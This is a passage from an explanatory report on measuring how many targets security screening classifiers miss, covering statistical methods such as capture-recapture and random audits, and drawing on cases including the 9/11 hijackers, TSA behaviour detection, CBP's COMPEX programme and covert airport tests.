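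| Low score, refrigerated | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| Low score, other | 8,000 | 400 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 | 57 | 100 |

Seven of the 57 known smugglers had low scores, so the uncorrected miss rate is 12%. The correction raises it to 50%. Treating all low-scoring lorries as one group would increase the estimated number of missed smugglers from 50 to 70 and the miss rate to 58%.

The estimate of 40 in the last group is based on only two discoveries, so chance alone leaves a range of about 5 to 144. More searches would narrow that range. But if officers searched nobody in the group, the formula would divide zero by zero, and no amount of data from the other groups would help.

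The method also assumes that the decision to check someone depends only on recorded information. Within each group, the unsearched lorries must be as likely to carry drugs as the searched ones. This is true by design if officers choose lorries at random, but not if they rely on things they notice but don't record.

The corrected miss rate leaves out smugglers whose disguise keeps them from ever being searched. Suppose officers never search the few hundred drivers who seem especially calm, and 60 of those drivers, all in the last group, are smugglers who have practised seeming calm. The table does not change, and the corrected miss rate is still 50%. But the true total is about 160 smugglers, of whom the classifier missed 110, or 69%.

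An analyst can replace the assumption with a range. If unsearched lorries might be anywhere from a third as likely to three times as likely to carry drugs as searched lorries in the same group, the miss rate is between 30% and 73%. The true rate is lower if officers have good instincts about which lorries to search, and higher if smugglers have good disguises. The range shows uncertainty that the single figure leaves out, but it depends on the factor of three, which has to come from outside the records.

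The correction would not have worked on TSA's database, which covered only referred passengers. Even for them, the database accepted no more than eight behaviours and six signs of deception. GAO could not tell whether officers had entered everything they saw or only enough to justify the referral, and concluded that the data could not show which behaviours predicted an outcome. TSA replied in its *Government Accountability Office (GAO) Draft Report* (2010) that government researchers had analysed nearly 100,000 reports from 2008. It added that an error rate of 3–5% was normal in a large database and did no harm if the errors were random.

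GAO answered that it was worried about unrecorded behaviours, not random errors, and its argument was the stronger one. Random typing errors mostly weaken a pattern, but if officers record only the behaviours that justify a referral, they can create a false pattern or hide a real one.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, differences between them can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. Researchers can observe whether a defendant would commit another crime on release only if he is released, so the most lenient judge, who releases the most people, provides the most outcomes.

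To compare a model with a stricter judge, the researchers start with the defendants whom the lenient judge released and hypothetically detain those the model rates riskiest, until the release rate matches the stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the people left free by the model and by the stricter judge went on to offend. The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of people.

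In security, the officer who searches most corresponds to the lenient judge, because searches reveal the outcomes. Suppose two officers are each randomly assigned 10,000 drivers. One searches 200 and finds 20 smugglers, while the other searches 1,000 and finds 36. The two queues should contain about the same number of smugglers, so the first officer probably missed at least 16 of 36, or 44%. With numbers this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 31.

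Comparing the two officers sets a lower limit on the first officer's miss rate but no upper limit, because the second officer let 9,000 drivers through without a search. Neither officer's count includes smugglers who looked ordinary to both. The comparison therefore reveals only the smugglers a more active officer would have found, and they are probably not the best disguised.

### Estimating a total from two lists

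Biologists have a method for counting animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish. This is called capture-recapture. With n₁ found by one channel, n₂ by another and m by both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

An agency could use a classifier as one channel and informants as the other. In the example, the classifier selects 54 of the 100 targets, and the checks expose them all. Informants independently identify 40, and 31 names are on both lists. The estimate is

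54 × 40 ÷ 31 = about 70

The two channels have found 63 different people, and the agency estimates that it is missing about seven. It is actually missing 37, because there are another 30 targets whom neither channel could have found. These people leave few traces in the data and tell nobody who might inform on them. The method correctly estimates the number of targets whom at least one channel could have found, but it leaves out the other 30.

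The usual formula for chance error also gives a misleadingly narrow range of about 62 to 77, well below 100. Adding more names would narrow the range further but would not move it closer to the truth.

The implied miss rate is 1 − m ÷ n₂, or 9 ÷ 40, which is 22.5%. This is the share of the informants' targets whom the classifier did not select, but the classifier missed 46% of all targets. The two rates would match, apart from chance, if informants were equally likely to find any target.

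Overlap between channels can make the estimate too low or too high. If both channels rely on the same conspicuous behaviour, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. TSA told GAO, for instance, that two teams of its officers had separately selected the "same extremist". Both teams, however, had learned to look for the same signs. If informants instead avoid people whom the agency is already watching, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. With only ten names in common, the estimate in the example would rise to 216.

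An analyst can use a third list to help show whether two channels depend on each other, but not to count people who appear on none of the three. Each list must also contain enough identifying information to match people across lists. TSA's referral database contained no names, so an analyst could not have compared it with a list of known suspects.

### The hijackers of 11 September 2001

Agencies sometimes learn later that someone they were looking for had passed through their system, and a review can then establish what the system did with that person. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 are an unusually complete case because investigators identified all 19. The screening system at the time, which the 9/11 Commission calls CAPPS and "Carnival Booth" calls CAPS, scored passengers against set criteria and was not a modern learned model.

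Accounts differ on how many of the hijackers CAPPS selected. A figure of six circulated in the debate about airport profiling. The 9/11 Commission staff counted nine in January 2004. In August, the Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) added that CAPPS had picked Mohamed Atta at random when he checked in at Portland, Maine, for a connecting flight. The Commission's *Notes* to its final report count ten.

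| Flight | Hijackers | Selected by profile | Selected for inadequate identification | Selected at random | Not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| American 77 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

According to the staff statement, the criteria chose the three men on American 77. The table attributes the other four CAPPS selections to the profile too, though some of these could have been random. On that count, the profile missed 12 of the 19 hijackers, or 63%, while the selection process as a whole missed nine, or 47%. The miss rate therefore depends on whether the system is defined as the profile alone or the whole selection process.

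The miss rate also varied sharply by airline. The process selected nine of the ten hijackers on American flights but only one of the nine on United. Each airline ran CAPPS itself, so differences in ticket data or in how staff applied the rules may have played a part. The teams' bookings may also have differed in ways that were relevant to the criteria. The published counts are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

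Selection made no difference to the outcome, and would have made none even if the profile had picked out every attacker. The government thought the main danger was a bomber who would put a bag on a plane and not board it himself, so the rules required extra precautions only for selected passengers' checked bags. Four of the ten selected men checked no bags. Staff scanned the bags of three others for explosives and held the bags of the remaining three until the men had boarded. Selection did not lead to a search of anyone's clothing or hand luggage, and all ten got on their planes.

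The hijackers also provide a small test of capture-recapture. The government put two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, on a State Department watchlist on 24 August 2001, according to Jonas and Harper. Both were among the ten hijackers whom the airport process selected. The estimated total is therefore 10 × 2 ÷ 2, or ten, when there were 19. Two names are far too few for a serious estimate, but the result is too low, as expected, because the nine hijackers on neither list don't enter the calculation.

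### Suspects who passed through airports with behaviour detection

In its 2010 review, GAO also looked for people TSA's behaviour detection officers might have missed. It examined the travel of key suspects in six terrorist plots and found that at least 16 had passed through airports in the programme, at least 23 times in total across eight airports. One boarded at Minneapolis in December 2007 on his way to join fighters in Somalia. Another left Newark in August 2008 for training in Pakistan and later pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda.

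These 23 cases are not proven misses, because GAO could not confirm that behaviour detection officers were at the checkpoints when the suspects went through. The referral database held no names, so GAO could not have used it to establish whether officers had referred any of them. Some of the travellers may also not have been targets as the programme defined them, which was people who posed a risk to aviation. A man on his way to a training camp, for example, may have had no plans to harm his flight and little reason to look afraid.

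Even if officers had been present every time and had referred none of the suspects, the programme's detection rate could still be above zero. If officers had an independent 12% chance of spotting a suspect on each trip, they would still have a 5% chance of missing suspects on all 23 trips. A 12% detection rate would be poor for a programme with about 3,000 officers and an annual cost of $212 million.

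Representative John Mica, who had requested the review, gave slightly higher figures, 17 people and 24 occasions, according to ASIS International's *Terrorists Slip Past TSA's Scientifically Untested Behavioral Threat Detection Program* (2010). His count included Faisal Shahzad, who had tried to bomb Times Square that month, and this probably explains the difference of one. Shahzad got past a checkpoint at an airport in the programme and boarded a flight to Dubai, but federal officers arrested him before take-off. If behaviour detection officers were there and overlooked him, the programme missed him even though the wider security system caught him.

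### How far discovered misses represent the rest

People who turn up in these reviews are again a selected group, because they were discovered by other means. GAO began with plots that law enforcement had already uncovered, so its sample could not include plotters whom no agency had discovered. It looked only at flights leaving the United States, and it did not trace the travel of all of the more than 400 people convicted of terrorism-related offences since 2001.

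In the earlier example with two kinds of target, the classifier misses 23 of the 50 familiar targets, who resemble past cases, and 46 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, who don't. If police later uncover half of the missed familiar targets and a tenth of the missed unfamiliar ones, a review will include about 12 familiar targets and about five unfamiliar ones. This will make it look as if the classifier mostly misses familiar targets, although two-thirds of the targets it misses are unfamiliar.

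Adding discovered misses to the training data is still worthwhile, since those five unfamiliar cases may be the only ones of their kind that the agency has. Discovered misses also show the minimum number of targets the classifier has missed, though not the maximum. If an agency can confirm that its classifier scored 17 targets and selected none of them, the classifier has missed at least 17, however good its other results look.

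Hindsight can also make common traits look like warning signs. Jonas and Harper report that 14 of the 19 hijackers had driving licences or identity cards from Florida or Virginia. Millions of other people had the same documents, so a review needs to compare the missed cases with a group of ordinary people. Jonas and Harper concede that it would be "Monday morning quarterbacking" to claim that a proper investigation would have caught all 19.

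GAO suggested that TSA could learn more from the 16 suspects by looking for recordings of people later charged with terrorism offences, since most checkpoints in the programme had cameras. The videos might show that officers had overlooked signs, or that terrorists generally display no identifying behaviour. Unlike the referral database, the videos could preserve what was observable about people whom officers did not select. A fair test would mix these videos with videos of ordinary passengers and have officers score both without knowing which was which.

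TSA agreed to study whether this was feasible, but warned that cameras very rarely capture terrorists at checkpoints. GAO noted that TSA often had no access to the recordings because it did not own the cameras. Reason Foundation's *TSA Behavior Detection Blasted by GAO* quotes a later GAO review, which concluded that ten years after developing the programme, TSA "cannot demonstrate the effectiveness of its behavior detection activities".

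## Random inspections and staged attempts as tests of missed cases

An agency can estimate how many targets its classifier misses by checking some of the unselected people and choosing them by lot. Every missed target then has the same chance of a check, however ordinary his record looks, so the agency doesn't need to know in advance what kind of target it is missing. If it checks a share f of the unselected people and finds x targets among them, the estimate is

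missed targets ≈ x ÷ f

A single estimate may be far out, but the average over many repetitions equals the true number. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

### How many people an agency would have to check

In the hypothetical population of one million people, 46 of the 998,080 unselected people are targets. If the agency randomly samples a fraction f of the unselected people, the chance that the sample contains no targets is about (1 − f)^46, which falls to 5% when f is 6.3%. The agency must therefore check about 63,000 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed target, compared with the 1,920 people the classifier selects.

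A sample of 63,000 contains about three missed targets on average. An agency that finds three will estimate that it missed about 48, but by chance alone the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 139, which puts its miss rate between 15% and 72%. At 50 random checks a day, the sample would also take three and a half years to collect, and targets may behave quite differently by then.

Common offences are far easier to measure. If a share p of unselected cases are offences, it takes roughly 3 ÷ p random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 5% of the import declarations that customs officers let through are false, 60 random inspections are enough for that chance, and about 460 are enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

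The same arithmetic shows that finding no targets in random checks proves little. If 10,000 checks find none, up to 3 in 10,000 of the unselected people could still be targets, or about 300 people. With 300 missed and 54 caught, the miss rate would be 85%.

These estimates assume that the inspection is accurate. If it exposes only 80% of the targets who undergo it, the estimate averages 37 instead of 46. Officers will miss whatever is in a hiding place they never open, even if they choose cars at random. False positives distort the estimate even more when targets are rare. If the inspection wrongly identifies one innocent person in a thousand as a target, a sample of 63,000 produces about 63 false discoveries along with the three real ones, and the agency will estimate that it missed more than 1,000 targets. A search for drugs rarely produces such errors, because officers can test what they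 find, but an interview about someone's intentions easily could.

### Sampling just below the threshold

Many missed targets have scores just below the selection cutoff, so an agency could save effort by drawing its sample from that range. The table compares the two approaches, first when targets behave as usual and then when they all imitate ordinary people on six of the nine measurements, as in the earlier example of disguise.

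| | All unselected people | Scores between 1.9 and 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 998,000 | about 26,900 |
| Missed targets, usual behaviour | 46 | 32 |
| Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | about 63,000 | about 2,400 |
| Missed targets, after imitation | 97 | 16 |

Sampling the band needs about a twenty-sixth of the checks and covers most of the misses, as long as targets behave as usual. After the imitation, the total number of missed targets more than doubles but the number of missed targets in the band halves, so an agency that sampled only the band would think its classifier had improved. Silent targets, whose blank records score exactly 0, would never be sampled.

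As a compromise, the agency can sample the band heavily and everyone else lightly, then weight each discovery by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. With 2,400 checks in each group, someone below the band has about a 1 in 400 chance of being checked, so finding one target there adds about 400 to the estimate. In the undisguised case, the agency has only a 3% chance of finding a target there. The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but it will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

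### Random examinations at the American border

CBP has used random inspection on a large scale in its Compliance Examination programme, COMPEX. A computer picks vehicles at random from those that officers have already cleared for entry, and officers then search them with a standard series of checks. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) explains how CBP turns the results into an interception rate for major violations:

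interception rate = violations found ÷ (violations found + audit rate × travellers not sent for a second inspection)

The audit rate is the share of randomly searched travellers with a violation. The miss rate is one minus the interception rate, and it covers the whole first stage of border control, including officers' judgement and any computer score.

In a hypothetical case, officers send 50,000 of a million cars for a second inspection and find 900 violations. Random searches of 10,000 of the other 950,000 cars find five more. Scaled up to all 950,000 cars, that is an estimated 475 missed violations, so officers intercept about 65% of violations and miss about 35%. Because the random searches found only five violations, the miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

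CBP's interception rate is not public because DHS deemed it sensitive, but GAO disclosed that CBP's target for the rate was lower than what it had already achieved every year from 2015 to 2018. The published figure is the compliance rate, the estimated share of private vehicles whose passengers obey all the relevant laws. It was above 99% in each of those years, against a target of 99.5%. About 104 million passenger vehicles entered by land in 2018, so even at the target rate, about 520,000 of them would have carried someone breaking a rule. The compliance rate also doesn't measure how many of the violators CBP caught.

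COMPEX shows that rare offences are much harder to measure. According to GAO, the programme's sample was so large that the national compliance rate had effectively no sampling error. But DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) says that COMPEX finds too few unlawful entrants to estimate reliably how many get through border posts, and that it is highly unlikely ever to find enough. CBP also considered extending the programme to lorries but decided against it, because violations are less frequent there, which would require a large sample, and each inspection takes longer.

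The term "major infractions" covers arrests connected with terrorism, drugs, currency and agricultural products, as well as matches with police and terrorist databases. Terrorism presumably makes up very little of this group, so an estimate of missed major infractions could be accurate overall and still be useless for terrorism. DHS also acknowledges the assumption that inspections and audits find every infraction, which it considers more plausible for airport customs checks, where officers search all the baggage, than for passenger screening.

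Random selection also depends on busy staff following the rules. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors in early versions of these American customs and immigration programmes did not always choose the sample correctly or search as thoroughly as required. An officer who lets a tired family go and searches the next car instead makes the sample less random. Automated selection of vehicles reduces this problem, but DHS reports that airports do not have automated selection.

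CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings and cut back examinations at airports in March 2020, when the pandemic reduced travel. As a result, DHS has no estimate of undetected major infractions for 2021 or 2022. Officials have since told GAO auditors that the programme will not operate in fiscal 2026 and that they don't know when it will resume (*Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). Meanwhile, CBP is adding machine learning to its screening without its main measure of missed cases.

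### Does a random share keep a model up to date?

Random inspections also add kinds of cases to the training data that the model would not have selected. The drawback is immediate, because each random inspection uses up a check that could have gone to a more suspicious person.

In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) simulated customs inspections using several years of import records from three African countries. Customs offices typically inspect only 1–5% of goods, and many already set aside a small random sample to learn about new kinds of fraud. In each simulated week, a model chose which declarations to inspect, and the results were added to its training data before the next choice. A strategy that reserved some inspections for a varied set of declarations that the model was unsure about eventually did better than one that always inspected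 the likeliest frauds.

This is good evidence for using some inspections for learning, but only indirect evidence for choosing them at random. The exploratory inspections went to uncertain cases, which seldom include well-disguised targets. Requiring variety among the inspected cases helps somewhat. Customs fraud is also common enough for a few inspections to find new examples. But in the running example, 50 random checks a day among the unselected people would find a target about once in 434 days.

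*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper on insurance fraud, shows that an insurer that always investigates the claims it considers most likely to be fraudulent may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. Suppose the insurer believes that 8% of type A claims and 5% of type B claims are fraudulent, while the true figures are 8% and 12%. It investigates only type A, keeps finding fraud at the expected rate and never discovers its mistake about type B. The paper therefore proposes a randomised rule that falls between this strategy and purely random selection.

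*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) cites earlier research which found that sampling the cases a model is uncertain about works better for tracking changes close to those cases, while random sampling works better for changes far from them. However, selecting cases only at random would detect very little fraud.

The Institute for Basic Science, where Kim's customs group works, suggests adjusting the exploratory share according to the model's current performance and how much the data have changed. This is sensible for customs fraud, but if targets are very rare, their behaviour can change completely without noticeably altering the data as a whole. An agency following the rule might then reduce the exploratory share just when it needed it.

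### What a covert test stages and counts

An agency can send people who pretend to be targets instead of waiting for a real one to turn up in a sample. In a covert test, a tester tries to get past the system with, for example, a false document or a simulated weapon. Only the tester and a few organisers know about the test, because staff who are warned will be more alert than usual and the measured miss rate will be too low.

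The organisers also have to decide what counts as detection. They need to record both whether the classifier selected the tester and whether the tester got through, so that they can distinguish the classifier's misses from those of the whole system.

CBP carried out 213 covert tests at land crossings from fiscal 2013 to 2018, according to GAO. That averages about one test every three years at each of the 110 land ports of entry. The tests included ones involving false documents and impostors, sniffer dogs, scanning equipment, and radiation and biological agents. Test summaries recorded what officers did and whether they stopped the tester. CBP had not included 135 of the tests in any wider analysis, and DHS withheld the results of all 213 from the public.

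Most of these tests examined the check, not how people were selected for it. A tester with a fake passport reveals little about a targeting classifier unless the rest of his record also looks like a target's. To test the classifier, organisers would have to stage that data too, either by building up a suitable travel history for a tester over several months or by inserting invented records into the scoring program. Invented records allow thousands of tests at little cost, but they can't show whether the agency would have collected those data about a real person.

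### Results from American airports

Martonosi and Barnett recount that undercover testers at 15 airports in 2003 repeatedly got weapons and explosives past the screeners. Most later official results come from the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog.

In testimony to Congress, DHS OIG (2015) reported that tests of the whole checkpoint in real working conditions had found failures of technology, procedure and human judgement, with consistent results at every airport. The tests covered eight airports, according to The Washington Times (2015), and the inspector general, John Roth, described "layers of security simply missing". After further checkpoint tests, DHS OIG (2017) made eight recommendations. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported weaknesses in staff performance, procedures and equipment, the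 same three areas as in 2017.

None of these official summaries contains a miss rate. DHS OIG withheld even the number of body scanner tests and the names of the airports. A public finding of "vulnerabilities" could mean that 2% of testers got through, or 90%. TSA also conducts its own covert tests and keeps the results secret. GAO found in 2019 that these tests had improved since TSA identified deficiencies in its testing process in 2015, but that more of them should reflect the most serious risks.

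There is a decent argument for not publishing the results, since a list of failures could help an attacker. Keeping them from the people who could fix the problem is harder to defend. The inspector general issued another checkpoint audit in November 2025, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS had restricted one key finding to 13 named people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, testified that the department had implemented all the recommendations. The inspector general wrote in March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this.

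All of these tests concern screening that every passenger goes through. They show how well a search works once someone undergoes it, but not how often a classifier selects the right people.

### The mock-passenger trial

In one trial, the psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando gave 204 people, including acting students and undercover detectives, cover stories and sent them through real security screening at European airports. The mock passengers earned extra money if they got through undetected. Live Science's *New Airplane Passenger Screening Method Outshines Old* reports that agents who looked for suspicious body language detected 3% of these passengers. Agents trained to hold an informal conversation, with open questions about things a genuine traveller would know, detected 66%.

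The difference is too large to be chance. If each method faced about 100 mock passengers, the plausible ranges for their detection rates are roughly 1–8% and 56–75%. The lower result is also relevant to TSA's behaviour detection programme, because it shows that a similar method missed 97% of the mock passengers, and a miss rate could not be calculated from TSA's own records.

Live Science gives no false alarm rate for either method, which matters because agents who suspected everybody would have detected all 204 mock passengers. The mock passengers also risked only their cover story and a bonus. A real attacker might be more frightened, and so easier to notice, or might have rehearsed for months.

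### How many tests are enough?

A small number of tests without a miss is weak evidence that the miss rate is low. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives a highest plausible miss rate of about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Tests, all detected | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
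| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 60 successful detections, an agency therefore can't rule out that one attempt in 20 would get through. A single miss in the 60 raises the limit to about 8%. The simple rule overstates the limit for small numbers of tests, so the table uses the exact formula. CBP ran only seven radiation tests at land crossings in six years. Even if it had passed all seven, a miss rate of one in three would have remained plausible.

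The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Sixty attempts by the same tester with the same false passport are closer to one test repeated 60 times, and they provide little evidence about other passports.

### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

In a fixed test, every tester follows the same script, which allows comparisons between airports and between years. But staff learn to recognise the test, and engineers may tune a model until it passes. Detection then improves only for the scripted attempt.

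CBP officials told GAO that they saw no need for another overall assessment of their false-document tests, because tests since the 2013 assessment had produced no new findings. GAO disagreed because technology, training and threats had changed since then, which meant officers might be missing impostors for different reasons. The officials accepted this and were preparing a new assessment focused on face recognition.

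Adaptive testers change their approach according to what has worked. The eight Marines who got past a person detector were adaptive because they invented their tricks after watching the system for six days. Such testers can find weaknesses that a script would not include, but the average of their results is hard to interpret. If they try ten methods five times each, and the system always detects nine of them and never detects the tenth, the detection rate is 90%, but an opponent who knows the tenth method faces no risk of detection. If the testers had stopped before trying the tenth method, the rate would have been 100%. The worst result is therefore more useful than the average, but it depends on how inventive the testers were and how long they had.

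Both kinds of test measure how well the system detects the testers' disguises. Real targets may use methods that no tester thought of, or use the same methods in different proportions, and the agency can't calculate its true miss rate without knowing those proportions. A disguise that defeats the system in a test proves a weakness exists, but not that anyone is exploiting it.

Unlike staged attempts, random inspection samples real targets, but it finds very few. Staged attempts can make its estimates more accurate by measuring how often inspectors miss hidden items. If random checks of 63,000 people find three targets, and inspectors find 80% of what testers hide, the estimate of missed targets rises from 48 to about 59. The corrected estimate is still too low if real smugglers hide things better than the testers do.

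### The burden on innocent people

Random checks of 63,000 people would find about three targets, with about 21,000 innocent people checked for each one. With the classifier, officers check about 35 people per target. If each random check took half an hour, the checks would occupy roughly 18 officers for a year. Checking half as many people would halve the work but leave a 23% chance of finding no targets.

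Random checks spread the burden evenly. In the earlier example, the classifier selected one group of innocent people four times as often as others because where they lived or worked raised their scores. A random sample includes both groups at the same rate, and being in it casts no suspicion on anyone. Random checks may also deter some offenders. But travellers dislike searches that nothing about them has prompted, and Martonosi and Barnett expect the share of airport passengers searched at random to stay small for this reason. DHS reports that CBP can't increase its COMPEX samples without delaying legitimate trade and travel.

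Staged attempts inconvenience far fewer innocent people than random inspections do, which is a strong practical reason to use them when targets are very rare. But if a test exposes a weakness, the agency may respond by searching everyone more thoroughly.

A check's intrusiveness matters as much as the number of people checked. Many drivers will put up with a random car search at a border, but a week of surveillance for each of 63,000 people with no evidence against them would be very hard to justify. An agency could have analysts read their files instead, which would be less intrusive but would find fewer targets and so make the estimate of missed cases too low. Armed forces face the same difficulty when they use a classifier to choose whom to attack, because the only random inspection they could decently carry out is to study more closely the records of people the classifier did not select.
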